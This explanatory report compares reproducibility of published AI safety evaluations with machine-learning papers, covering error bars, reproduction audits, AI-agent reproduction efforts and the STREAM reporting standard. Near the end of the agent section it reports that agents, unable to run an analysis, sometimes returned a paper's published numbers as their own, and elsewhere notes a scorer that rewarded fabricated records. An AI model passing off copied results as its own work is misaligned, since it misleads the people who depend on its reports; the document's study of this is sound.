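# Reproducibility of published AI safety evaluations, compared with machine-learning papers

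## What does it take to reproduce a test score?

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what the model is able to do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers run these tests around the release of a model and publish the results in a model report (also called a model card or system card), where they support claims about how risky the model is. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for such reports, that the reports are often written in the style of a scientific preprint but leave out basic details of method.

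Machine-learning research has had a similar problem for longer. A typical paper claims that a new method beats older ones on some test, and other researchers who try to reproduce the numbers often cannot. This led to reproducibility audits, which systematically check many publications, either by counting what each one documents or by trying to get its results again. Practices for testing finished AI models are newer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

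Many developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or withhold a model, and they use evaluations to check whether a model has reached one. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy from the evaluation group METR, sorts models into risk tiers by capability and describes the safeguards for each tier. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, also uses risk tiers. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Governments also run tests. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses new models and has agreed to support evaluation during federal procurement. A wrong result can lead to too much caution or too little, and too little is hard to correct once the developer has let anyone download the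 model.

### Three ways to check a result

Researchers disagree on what to call the different kinds of checking. Some use "reproducibility" for reusing the original data and code and "replicability" for getting similar findings with new data; others swap the two meanings. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a survey at a computing conference where only 32% of respondents said they could accurately tell "reproducibility", "replicability" and "repeatability" apart. It is easier to start from what the team doing the checking does.

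The easiest check is to rerun the original code on the original data. This catches miscopied numbers and code that no longer runs, but little else. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, remarks that running the same program on the same hardware only means that someone else pushes a button. A bug in the original code will produce the same wrong answer again, so Desai and colleagues count a rerun as reproduction only if the second team also checks that the code does what the authors describe.

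A second team can instead write its own code from the published description. This tests the description itself, which is often incomplete. Gundersen gives the example of a team that tried to reproduce the results of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing systems, and found several details missing from the first paper.

The most demanding check is to test the same conclusion with new data or a new experiment. For a biology test, that might mean writing new questions, or observing whether novices with access to the model do better at a laboratory task than novices without it. Desai and colleagues argue that when the result of such a test differs from that of a rerun, the new test's result should generally take precedence.

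What the first team shared determines how much of this a second team can attempt. Gundersen distinguishes four types of reproducibility on that basis. The right-hand column applies them to a test of a language model.

| Type | What the second team has | For a language-model test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 Description | Text only | The model report |
| R2 Code | Text and code | The report, plus the script that sends the questions and marks the answers |
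| R3 Data | Text and data | The report, plus the questions and answer key |
| R4 Experiment | Text, code and data | All of these |

More sharing makes reproduction easier but success less informative. If a conclusion survives an R1 attempt, with new code and new data, it does not depend on one particular program or dataset. An R1 failure is harder to interpret, because the original result may be wrong or the description may be poor. The scheme also fits safety evaluations imperfectly. The code and data from a machine-learning paper are usually enough to build what the paper studies, but a safety evaluation studies a finished model, and R4 materials are useless to a team without access to that model.

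Gundersen also distinguishes an identical outcome from a consistent conclusion. He counts an experiment as reproduced when independent investigators follow the shared documentation and draw the same conclusion, even if their raw numbers differ. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) applied this distinction by marking each repeated experiment as identical, consistent or failed. Of the 46 experiments in a 2012 article by Li, Niu and Xiao, 37% were identical, 37% were consistent and 26% failed, which Gundersen and colleagues classed as a partial success.

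Two teams can also get nearly the same score and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% as its warning line. If the first team gets 52% and the second gets 49%, their results fall on opposite sides of that line.

### What lies behind a score of 52%

In an invented example, a developer reports that its new model scored 52% on a benchmark of 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a definition of a benchmark as test datasets combined with a way of measuring performance on them. The score is hard to interpret without a baseline, or comparison point, which is usually a rival method in a machine-learning paper and human experts or an earlier model in a safety evaluation. A score of 52% is alarming if virologists average 30%, but much less so if they average 90%.

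To obtain the 52% again, a second team would have to know at least the following:

- Which version of the model the developer tested. One name can cover several versions with different tools and safeguards, and a version with safeguards may refuse questions that another version answers.
- Which questions, in what form. OpenAI used a biology benchmark called ProtocolQA in its report on the o3 model, but turned its multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. It also ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because of trouble with its infrastructure.
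- The prompt, meaning the instructions that surround each question. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and no two use the same wording and settings.
- The scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Epoch AI reports that a change of scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for the model GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.
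- The sampling settings. A language model normally picks each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Many models also have an adjustable reasoning effort.
- The number of attempts at each question, and whether the score counts the average attempt or the best one.
- The grader: the person, program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Picking out a letter from A to D is simple. Grading a paragraph about cell culture requires a marking scheme, and a different grading model can give a different score.

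Several of these belong to elicitation, which covers everything the testers do to draw out a model's best performance, including any extra training (fine-tuning). In a safety test, weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Strong elicitation also has a risk, since testers who keep adjusting the prompt until the score rises may fit it to those particular questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends making adjustments on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance's rule of thumb is to keep 20–30% of the questions for the final score, so a 100-question benchmark would have only 20 to 30 left for it.

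The list is somewhat different for papers that train a model. It includes the hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenter chooses rather than values the model learns from data, such as the learning rate (how strongly each round of training changes the model). It also includes the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so fixes, among other things, the model's starting state. The seed can greatly affect the score. Desai and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Pham and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small neural network, 16 times with identical hyperparameters and different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%.

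A safety evaluation tests a model that has already been trained, so it avoids the randomness of training, but the model's outputs can still vary between runs. Not every company that runs models for customers lets them set a random seed. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation either, partly because of how the company's computers batch requests.

### How far may a second score differ?

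Even a team with the whole list should not expect exactly 52%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have asked. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference, and for questions marked right or wrong it is

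√(score × (1 − score) / number of questions) = √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 42% to 62%.

If a second team writes 100 new questions of the same kind, its score also has a standard error of about 5 points. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(5² + 5²), or roughly 7 points, so chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to 14 points (two standard errors). A second score anywhere between 38% and 66% would not suggest that either team had made a mistake.

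Reusing the same 100 questions removes only the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Miller splits the variance of a score into that part and a part from randomness in the model's answers. In his illustration, where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, randomness in the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance. Two single runs of one model on the same 100 questions could then differ by 11 points through luck alone. They would not differ at all if the model always gave the same answer to the same question. Asking each question four times and averaging would halve the total variance.

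When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for the model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with 198 questions those differences were not statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for this kind of analysis, re-examines a public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not significant.

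The simple formula can also understate the error because it assumes that questions are independent, and ten questions about one laboratory protocol are not. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars also tend to be too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The problem is clearest for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 100 questions wrong, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model with a true success rate of 3%, which may matter for a dangerous ability, would get all 100 wrong about one time in twenty.

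These margins matter for regulation. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model partly because its benchmark scores are no higher, within a negligible margin of error. If both models answer the same 100 questions and their results are moderately correlated (0.5), the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5 points, which is hardly negligible. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also tells companies to allow a safety margin for measurement error, which would have to be wide on a benchmark this small.

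### Reporting, reproducibility and validity

Reproducing a score doesn't show that the test measures the right thing. An evaluation has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure, and external validity if its results carry over to conditions outside the test. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) rightly lists external validity and reproducibility as separate aims, since a result can have one without the other.

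A developer could report every item on the list above for its virus benchmark and still have an invalid result. Perhaps the questions test textbook recall, while the real obstacle to making a weapon is laboratory skill. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, reports that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low.

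A perfectly repeatable score can also reveal nothing about the models being tested. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which the scaffold made the decisions that mattered, so seven models submitted byte-identical work. The scoring program checked only the form of the submitted records, so a fabricated set scored as high as the correct one. Anyone could rerun that test and get the same score.

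Some results are sound, but outsiders cannot check them. A company might write an excellent biology test with expert help and run it on a version of the model without safeguards that it never releases. It also has reasons to keep the questions private, because they might help an attacker and later models might learn the answers in training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST started a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data away from models beforehand. This secrecy protects the score from memorised answers but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

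The EU's code allows for such cases. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is close to Gundersen's R4, but it does not require public reproducibility. A company can also show reproducibility by securely giving enough of its data, code and methods to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

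## What have reproducibility audits of machine-learning papers found?

Reproducibility audits either check what papers document or try to reproduce their results. Checking documentation is quick enough to cover thousands of papers, but a fully documented result may still be wrong, and an expert reader can sometimes easily fill in missing details. Reproduction tests the result itself, but it can take anywhere from hours to years per paper, so the samples are small. The success rate also depends on who tries and how soon they give up.

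### Counting what papers document

In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) surveyed 400 papers published at two large AI conferences, IJCAI and AAAI, between 2013 and 2016. Of these, 325 reported experiments. They checked each of these for 16 items. Five concerned the method, such as a stated research question or pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in code-like steps). Four concerned the data, and seven concerned the experiment, including its code, hardware and hyperparameters.

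No paper documented all 16 items, or even all five method items. The average paper documented 26% of the method items. The method and data scores together average 25%, and adding the experiment score brings the average to 24%. The abstract puts the figure at 20% to 30% "for each factor", meaning each group, but that range comes from these combined scores at the different conferences. The overall averages imply scores of roughly 24% for data and 22% for the experiment, so the abstract's statement is still about right.

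For six of the 16 items, Gundersen and Kjensmo gave credit only for an explicit mention, so a paper that tested a hypothesis without using a word like "hypothesis" lost the point. This lowers the average without making the experiment any harder to repeat. They concluded that documentation practices "render most of the reported research results irreproducible", but a count of documented items can't establish that, and they did not try to reproduce any results. The score across all three groups rose from 21% in 2013–14 to 27% in 2016.

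### Reproducing papers without the authors' code

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reported reproducing 162 of 255 papers (63.5%) that he had tried to implement himself between 2012 and 2017, the oldest of which dated from 1984. He wrote his own code from the text of each paper, and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He did not require the numbers to match exactly. For example, if a paper claimed a 700-fold speed-up and he got 300-fold, he accepted it.

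Raff compares this with "26% reproducibility" in Gundersen and Kjensmo's survey, and Gundersen and colleagues later cited the same 26% as an indirect estimate of how much AI research is reproducible. But Raff's figure is a share of papers, while the 26% is the share of method items that an average paper documents.

In the more useful part of his study, Raff compared 26 features of each paper with the outcomes. Some of the comparisons follow.

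| Feature | Value | Papers reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings needed to write the code | One | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| | Two or three | 70 of 78 (90%) |
| | Four or five | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| | Six or more | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Hyperparameters | Specified | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| | Not specified | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Emphasis | Empirical | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| | Theoretical | 31 of 84 (37%) |
| Authors' own code | Released | 92 of 136 (68%) |
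| | Not released | 70 of 119 (59%) |
| Computing cluster | Needed | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Authors' response to questions | Replied | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| | Did not reply | 1 of 24 (4%) |

Readability was the strongest predictor, but Raff measured it by how often he had to reread a paper while implementing it, which is close to measuring how hard the paper was to reproduce. The figures on hyperparameters are more informative because he could get that information directly from the paper. Raff reproduced 14 of the 17 papers with very detailed pseudocode and 58 of the 79 with none, but only 23 of the 57 that gave just a terse list of steps. Papers with more equations per page were reproduced less often. Those with more tables were reproduced more often, perhaps because a table gives the second team an exact number to aim for.

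The difference in reproducibility between papers with and without released code was not statistically significant. Raff did not use the released code, so this result can't show whether having it helps. It only suggests that authors who release code don't write noticeably clearer papers.

Raff reproduced 63.5% of papers overall and 84% of the 26 whose authors answered him. Gundersen and colleagues describe the replies as raising his success rate from the first figure to the second, but the higher rate covers only those 26 papers. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and reproduced 23 of them, or 46%, which is below his overall rate. He may have written mostly about the hard ones. A reply could supply a missing detail, but authors who answer questions may also have written better papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep going.

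He found no sign that papers had become easier or harder to reproduce over the years, and concluded that either there was no reproducibility crisis or it had been going on for decades. Few of the papers in his sample were from before 2000, though. The bigger limitation is that he did all the work himself. He chose many of the papers for a software library he was writing, and for some well-known methods he could consult lecture notes. He was also very patient, and worked on one paper on and off for four and a half years. He didn't record why attempts failed, but he remembers unclear notation, missing steps and missing hyperparameters, and says he rarely suspected that a result was false.

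### Does sharing code and data help?

Gundersen and colleagues set a much tighter limit of 40 hours per paper and did not contact the papers' authors. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, 30 in all, and rejected eight because they could not get the data or the hardware. They would have rejected a safety evaluation with private questions for the same reason. Of the remaining 22 papers, seven came with both code and data, and 15 with data only.

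The abstract reports that 86% of the papers with code and data were "fully or partly reproduced", against 33% of those with data only. The paper's table of grouped results agrees with this:

| Available to the second team | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Reproduced at least in part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) |

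The paper makes two small errors elsewhere. The text gives the second fraction as "five out of ten", but 33% is five out of 15. The table of individual studies also labels a second code-and-data paper a failure, although six of its 16 experiments ran and all six agreed with the original. That is a success under the paper's own rules, so the grouped table looks right.

Those rules are generous because Gundersen and colleagues judge a paper only on the experiments they completed, counting each run of one method on one dataset as an experiment. One of the five full successes rests on a single experiment out of ten. Among the data-only papers, a 2012 article by Akay and Karaboga contained 68 experiments. Gundersen's team completed eight and got a consistent result in one, so the article counts as a partial success and is one of the five papers included in the 33%. The team finished every experiment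 for only three papers, none of which had shared code.

The samples are also very small. With one more failure, the 86% would have been 71%. The 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) are 49% to 97% for the papers with code and data, and 15% to 58% for the others. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The result fits what most researchers would expect, but it is weak evidence of the effect's size. It also doesn't show whether the code itself helped, because people who share code may be more careful in other ways.

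Raff had a much higher success rate without the authors' code (63.5%) than Gundersen and colleagues had with data only (33%). The time limit on the data-only attempts probably explains much of the difference. Five of those 15 attempts produced no result, three of them because time ran out. Raff also knew his subfield well, whereas the other team attempted highly cited papers from across AI.

Gundersen and colleagues also recorded 20 kinds of problem and checked which were associated with failed reproductions. Poorly described data stood out. Reproduction failed in all five cases where the dataset online did not match the one in the article, and in all four where the article didn't say how the authors had split the data for training and testing. Poor documentation of code seemed not to matter. This may be partly an artefact, because a team can record most problems with code only when there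 is code to look at, and six of the seven attempts on papers with code succeeded. Unspecified random seeds, for instance, turned up only in papers that the team reproduced.

Specifying hyperparameters predicted successful reproduction in Raff's sample but not in the other study's smaller sample. A later section covers studies of tuning, which bear on this more directly.

### The estimate that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%

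Most papers in these audits are now at least ten years old. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covers many more papers, including recent ones. The team used a language model to read 56,800 papers published from 2014 to 2024 at five conferences (AAAI, IJCAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). For the roughly 92% that reported experiments, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, on open code, open datasets, data splits, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental setup. The team compared the model's answers with human labels on 160 randomly chosen papers and found it accurate on most items, but less so on data splits and software versions.

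Documentation improved over the decade. The share of papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The share documenting at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%, but only 1.7% of papers documented all seven in 2024.

Coakley and colleagues then estimate how many of these papers another team could reproduce. They take the two rates from the 22-paper study, 86% with code and data and 33% with data only, and weight them by the share of papers in each group:

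| | 2014 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open code and open data | 11% | 64% |
| Open data only | 57% | 27% |
| No open data | 32% | 9% |
| Estimated reproducible | 0.86 × 11% + 0.33 × 57% ≈ 28% | 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64% |

(The two figures of 64% for 2024 are a coincidence. One is a share of papers that the model counted, and the other is the estimate.)

The team states plainly that this estimate is an inference, since nobody reran any of the 56,800 papers. The calculation holds the two reproduction rates constant for 11 years, so only changes in sharing can alter the estimate. It would still have gone up if papers with code had become harder to reproduce, for example because they now need far more computing power. The rates come from famous papers of 2012 to 2016, and "reproduced" includes partial successes. Other teams have had lower success rates with open materials. Gundersen and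 colleagues cite a 2022 study by Arvan, Pina and Parde that reproduced only 25% of eight language-processing papers from their open code and data.

The small samples also make the 2024 estimate uncertain. It would be 35% if both rates were at the bottom of their confidence intervals and 78% if both were at the top.

The treatment of papers without open data also affects the trend. Coakley and colleagues say they exclude these papers because their reproduction rate is unknown, but they keep the papers in the total, which amounts to assuming that none can be reproduced. Removing them from the total would give about 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024, a smaller increase than the one from 28% to 64%.

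### Is code sharing now falling?

Coakley and colleagues count a paper's code as open if the paper mentions a link to it. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, tried to download the code for each of 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. They then had a language model inspect the files.

In 2024 the team could download training or test code for about half of the papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, while Coakley and colleagues found open code for 69% of papers across their five conferences. At NeurIPS 2025 the model picked out a likely code link in 5,066 papers, but the team found training or test code for only 2,608. Some of the links were dead, some led to other people's tools, and some repositories contained only a short description.

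Hicsonmez and colleagues report a "marked decline" in code sharing at all five conferences in 2025. The counts in their appendix support a narrower claim. Dividing them by the number of accepted papers gives these shares:

| Conference | Years compared | Training or test code | Training code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVPR | 2024 and 2025 | 46% → 44% | 43% → 39% |
| ICCV | 2023 and 2025 | 48% → 41% | 46% → 35% |
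| ICLR | 2024 and 2025 | 52% → 51% | 49% → 45% |
| ICML | 2024 and 2025 | 44% → 44% | 40% → 39% |
| NeurIPS | 2024 and 2025 | 51% → 49% | 47% → 36% |

The share of papers with any code fell clearly at ICCV, slightly at CVPR and NeurIPS, and hardly at all at ICLR and ICML. The share with training code fell at all five conferences, including by 11 percentage points in a year at NeurIPS. With only test code and a trained model, a second team can check the model's score but not whether the paper's method produces such a model.

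Some of the fall may be due to late code releases. Authors often promise code and release it late, if at all, and the 2025 papers had had the least time. The team also used a small language model for the inspection and checked its answers by hand on only 100 papers. So it is too early to say that the previous decade's trend has reversed. It does seem to have stalled, and Coakley and colleagues also see slower growth in the last years of their data.

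Since many authors will not release code, Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest checks that don't require it. Authors would submit their training logs, the model's raw outputs and the scoring script, which a reviewer would rerun. Five experienced reviewers took about five minutes on average to do this for a short script and up to an hour for a longer one. The check catches errors in scoring and reporting but would not catch faked outputs.

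### Did conference checklists make a difference?

In 2019 NeurIPS began asking authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist covering topics such as code, data and computing resources. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023. ICLR has instead had an optional reproducibility statement since 2022. Gundersen and colleagues, who reviewed several of these checklists, report that sharing code and data is encouraged but not required.

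Sharing was already growing before 2019 and has grown since. Coakley and colleagues therefore compared how fast each of their seven items was rising before and after each of five conferences introduced its checklist or statement. The rise was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than expected by chance (p = 0.84). Only hardware reporting sped up at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, its yearly rise went from less than one percentage point to almost 12.

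The pooled result combines conferences that differed. At NeurIPS, five of the seven items rose faster after the checklist, compared with one of seven at AAAI. Five of seven could easily be luck, and the two exceptions were open code and open data, which probably matter most. Still, the pattern would be expected if a checklist prompts authors to add a sentence about their hardware but doesn't persuade them to release code or data.

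This is not strong evidence that checklists fail. The share of papers with open data was already high and had little room to grow, and ICML had only two years of data after the change. Authors can also choose a conference with its requirements in mind. Gundersen and colleagues cite an earlier report by Pineau and others, which credited the checklist with an increase in public code at NeurIPS and ICML. But code sharing was already rising steeply, so a simple before-and-after comparison would tend to favour the checklist, and the comparison of trends is more convincing.

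In the same data, papers with at least one industry author had the higher documentation rate in 200 of 378 comparisons, and purely academic papers had it in 177. Industry papers have been ahead since 2018. This is some evidence against the idea that companies document their research less well than universities. As a possible explanation, Coakley and colleagues note that the share of papers with industry authors has declined, and suggest that the ones companies still send to conferences may be essentially academic research. If so, the finding applies less to other company publications.

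### AI agents as reproducers

Reproducing a whole conference's papers used to be too slow to attempt, but AI agents, which are models that write and run code with little supervision, have made it possible to try. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the research site AlphaXiv organised the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's instructions for the agents, set the aim of reproducing the major claims of every paper at that year's conference. Participants picked a paper, had a coding agent try to reproduce its claims and published a logbook of what the agent had tried. An automated judge then checked the logbooks, and each verified claim counted towards a leaderboard (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026).

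Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the company's own account of the results, that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. A paper usually makes several claims, so the first standard is easy to meet and the second is hard, and neither figure is comparable with Raff's 63.5%. Participants also chose their own papers, and many attempts were inconclusive because the authors had not shared what the agent needed or the agent tested the claim only on a small scale.

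For 23% of the papers, at least one attempt falsified or contested a claim. Some of these findings held up, including an error in a theorem about robustness and a paper whose code optimised a different quantity from the one in its theory. Others did not hold up. For example, the organisers withdrew one finding of error because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. The 23% is therefore not a count of papers with errors, and Abid concludes that this kind of work still needs human oversight.

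A smaller audit included more human checking. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how the STAI-X 2026 conference examined all 36 of its accepted papers before publication. For every figure and table with experimental results, the papers' authors stated which script produced it, how long the script took and how much of the result an outsider could reproduce. An agent had 30 minutes to examine each of the 133 results. A second agent reviewed its findings, and people decided which problems to raise with the authors. The conference would not publish a paper until its authors had resolved those problems.

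The agent got 48 of the 133 results to run at least in part, and 85 attempts failed. In 68 of the 85 failures, the second agent judged that the authors had nothing to fix, for example because they had said in advance that the full experiment took days, or that they could share only a demonstration because the data were private. Three of the 48 results that ran still had a problem, because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper. That left 20 problems in ten papers, nine of them in a single paper. Most involved missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues, though for six of them the agent had only confirmed that the missing code was now there, without reproducing the result.

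The agents also made mistakes. In the second round, one reported that a calculation was missing when it was elsewhere in the same repository, and a human reviewer withdrew the complaint. The agents' verdicts also varied between runs. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit three times on 39 results from the ten papers with problems, the agents asked for changes to 22, 25 and 21 of the results. When the agents got a blank form instead of the authors' statements, the numbers rose to 28, 29 and 27.

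Authors' statements therefore prevented some unnecessary requests, but they could also lead an agent to miss a real problem. One team of authors said to build a table from saved results, and all three agents given that instruction did so. One agent without the instruction examined the code that had generated the data and found that its threshold differed from the one in the paper.

Dong and colleagues also cite a test on social-science papers. When missing materials made the analysis impossible to run, agents that had access to the published paper sometimes returned its numbers as their own.

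## What do audits of published safety evaluations find?

Audits of safety evaluations have examined documents. Some count how many recommended details a report contains, and others judge whether an outsider could check its claims. These audits can show where reports lack detail, but not how many of the results are wrong. Researchers have tried to reproduce hundreds of machine-learning papers themselves, and participants in the ICML 2026 project used AI agents to attempt over 2,000 more. Nobody appears to have made a similar attempt on the results in model reports.

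### What should a model report contain?

STREAM is a standard written specifically for dangerous-capability tests. It grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti, a co-author, had made for analysing companies' tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. McCaslin and colleagues describe how the three lead authors each extended the checklist independently, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the team adjusted the wording in response.

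The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which ability and which kind of attacker the test concerns, which scores would indicate or rule out danger, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the marking scheme, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
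| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and other techniques |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions, or else why there were none and what the comparison is instead |
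| Interpretation of results | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts for the near future, the time available to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum that earns half a point and further requirements for a full point. For example, on the criterion about scores that would indicate or rule out danger, a developer earns the half point by stating whether the result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a worrying ability. For the full point, the developer must also give the relevant score ranges, justify them briefly, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test.

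Only information in the model report counts. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears in the benchmark's original paper but not in the model report. Developers may leave out sensitive details without penalty if an independent body attests that it has seen them.

STREAM covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. It does not cover red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model, or studies that measure how much a model helps people with a task. McCaslin and colleagues thought extending the standard to areas such as cybersecurity would be fairly straightforward. As of December 2026, no extension or second version appears to have followed.

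McCaslin and colleagues wanted to repeat the success of reporting standards in other fields, and they call the NeurIPS checklist "perhaps the most successful example" in machine learning. That precedent is shaky, because Coakley and colleagues found that documentation generally grew no faster after conferences introduced checklists. STREAM's narrow questions are meant to prevent empty compliance. For example, they cover the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether a report describes how the developer built the test. A vague sentence would not satisfy those questions, but STREAM is voluntary, so developers can ignore it altogether.

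### How much did three detailed reports contain?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three auditors had helped write the standard.

Two of the three reviewers independently rated every benchmark in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports and noted the passages that supported each rating. Only one did so for the Gemini report, for lack of time. All three then went through the ratings together, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the ratings.

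This is a careful procedure, but the main text gives no figures for how often the raters agreed or how many ratings changed after the companies replied. Under STREAM's own criteria, developers should report the agreement between human graders. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings, so small differences between reports probably mean little.

The overall totals use the best rating that any benchmark in any of the three reports received on each criterion. By this measure, the reports fully met eight criteria, partly met eight and did not meet seven. The main result is therefore that at least one report at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. Under STREAM's own scoring, this result would earn 12 points out of 23.

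But this best rating describes an imaginary report that combines the strengths of all three. The results for individual benchmarks were much lower:

| Report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset, on biology research skills (this report's best) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
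| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions, and a set of proxy questions on weapons of mass destruction (this report's joint best) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Reed and colleagues don't explain why they count 23 criteria when the standard lists 28. The likely reason is that some criteria are alternatives. Three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones. Three apply if there is a human baseline and two if there isn't. Counting each set of alternatives once removes three criteria for grading and two for baselines, which leaves 23.

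The totals for individual benchmarks support this reading. A test with a grader should have 23 applicable criteria with a human baseline and 22 without one. A test that needs no grader, such as a multiple-choice test, should have 20 or 19. These are the four totals in the table.

The reports also differed in how they presented results from the same test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, and the other two did the reverse.

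The seven criteria that no report met, even partly, include giving an example question, describing elicitation in enough detail, and stating what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Companies may have had reasons for some of these omissions, since details of elicitation could help an attacker or a competitor, but a single example question would do little harm.

The criterion about a different conclusion also shows how much the ratings depend on the raters. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but Reed and colleagues wanted to know how results across benchmarks would combine to raise or lower the company's overall risk assessment. That is a reasonable request, but a more lenient rater might have given Anthropic partial credit.

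The audit also leaves out some evidence that may matter more than benchmark scores. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Anthropic's report included a controlled trial of how much its model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. STREAM's first version does not apply to trials, so the audit does not cover how well Anthropic documented this one.

### Are those three reports typical?

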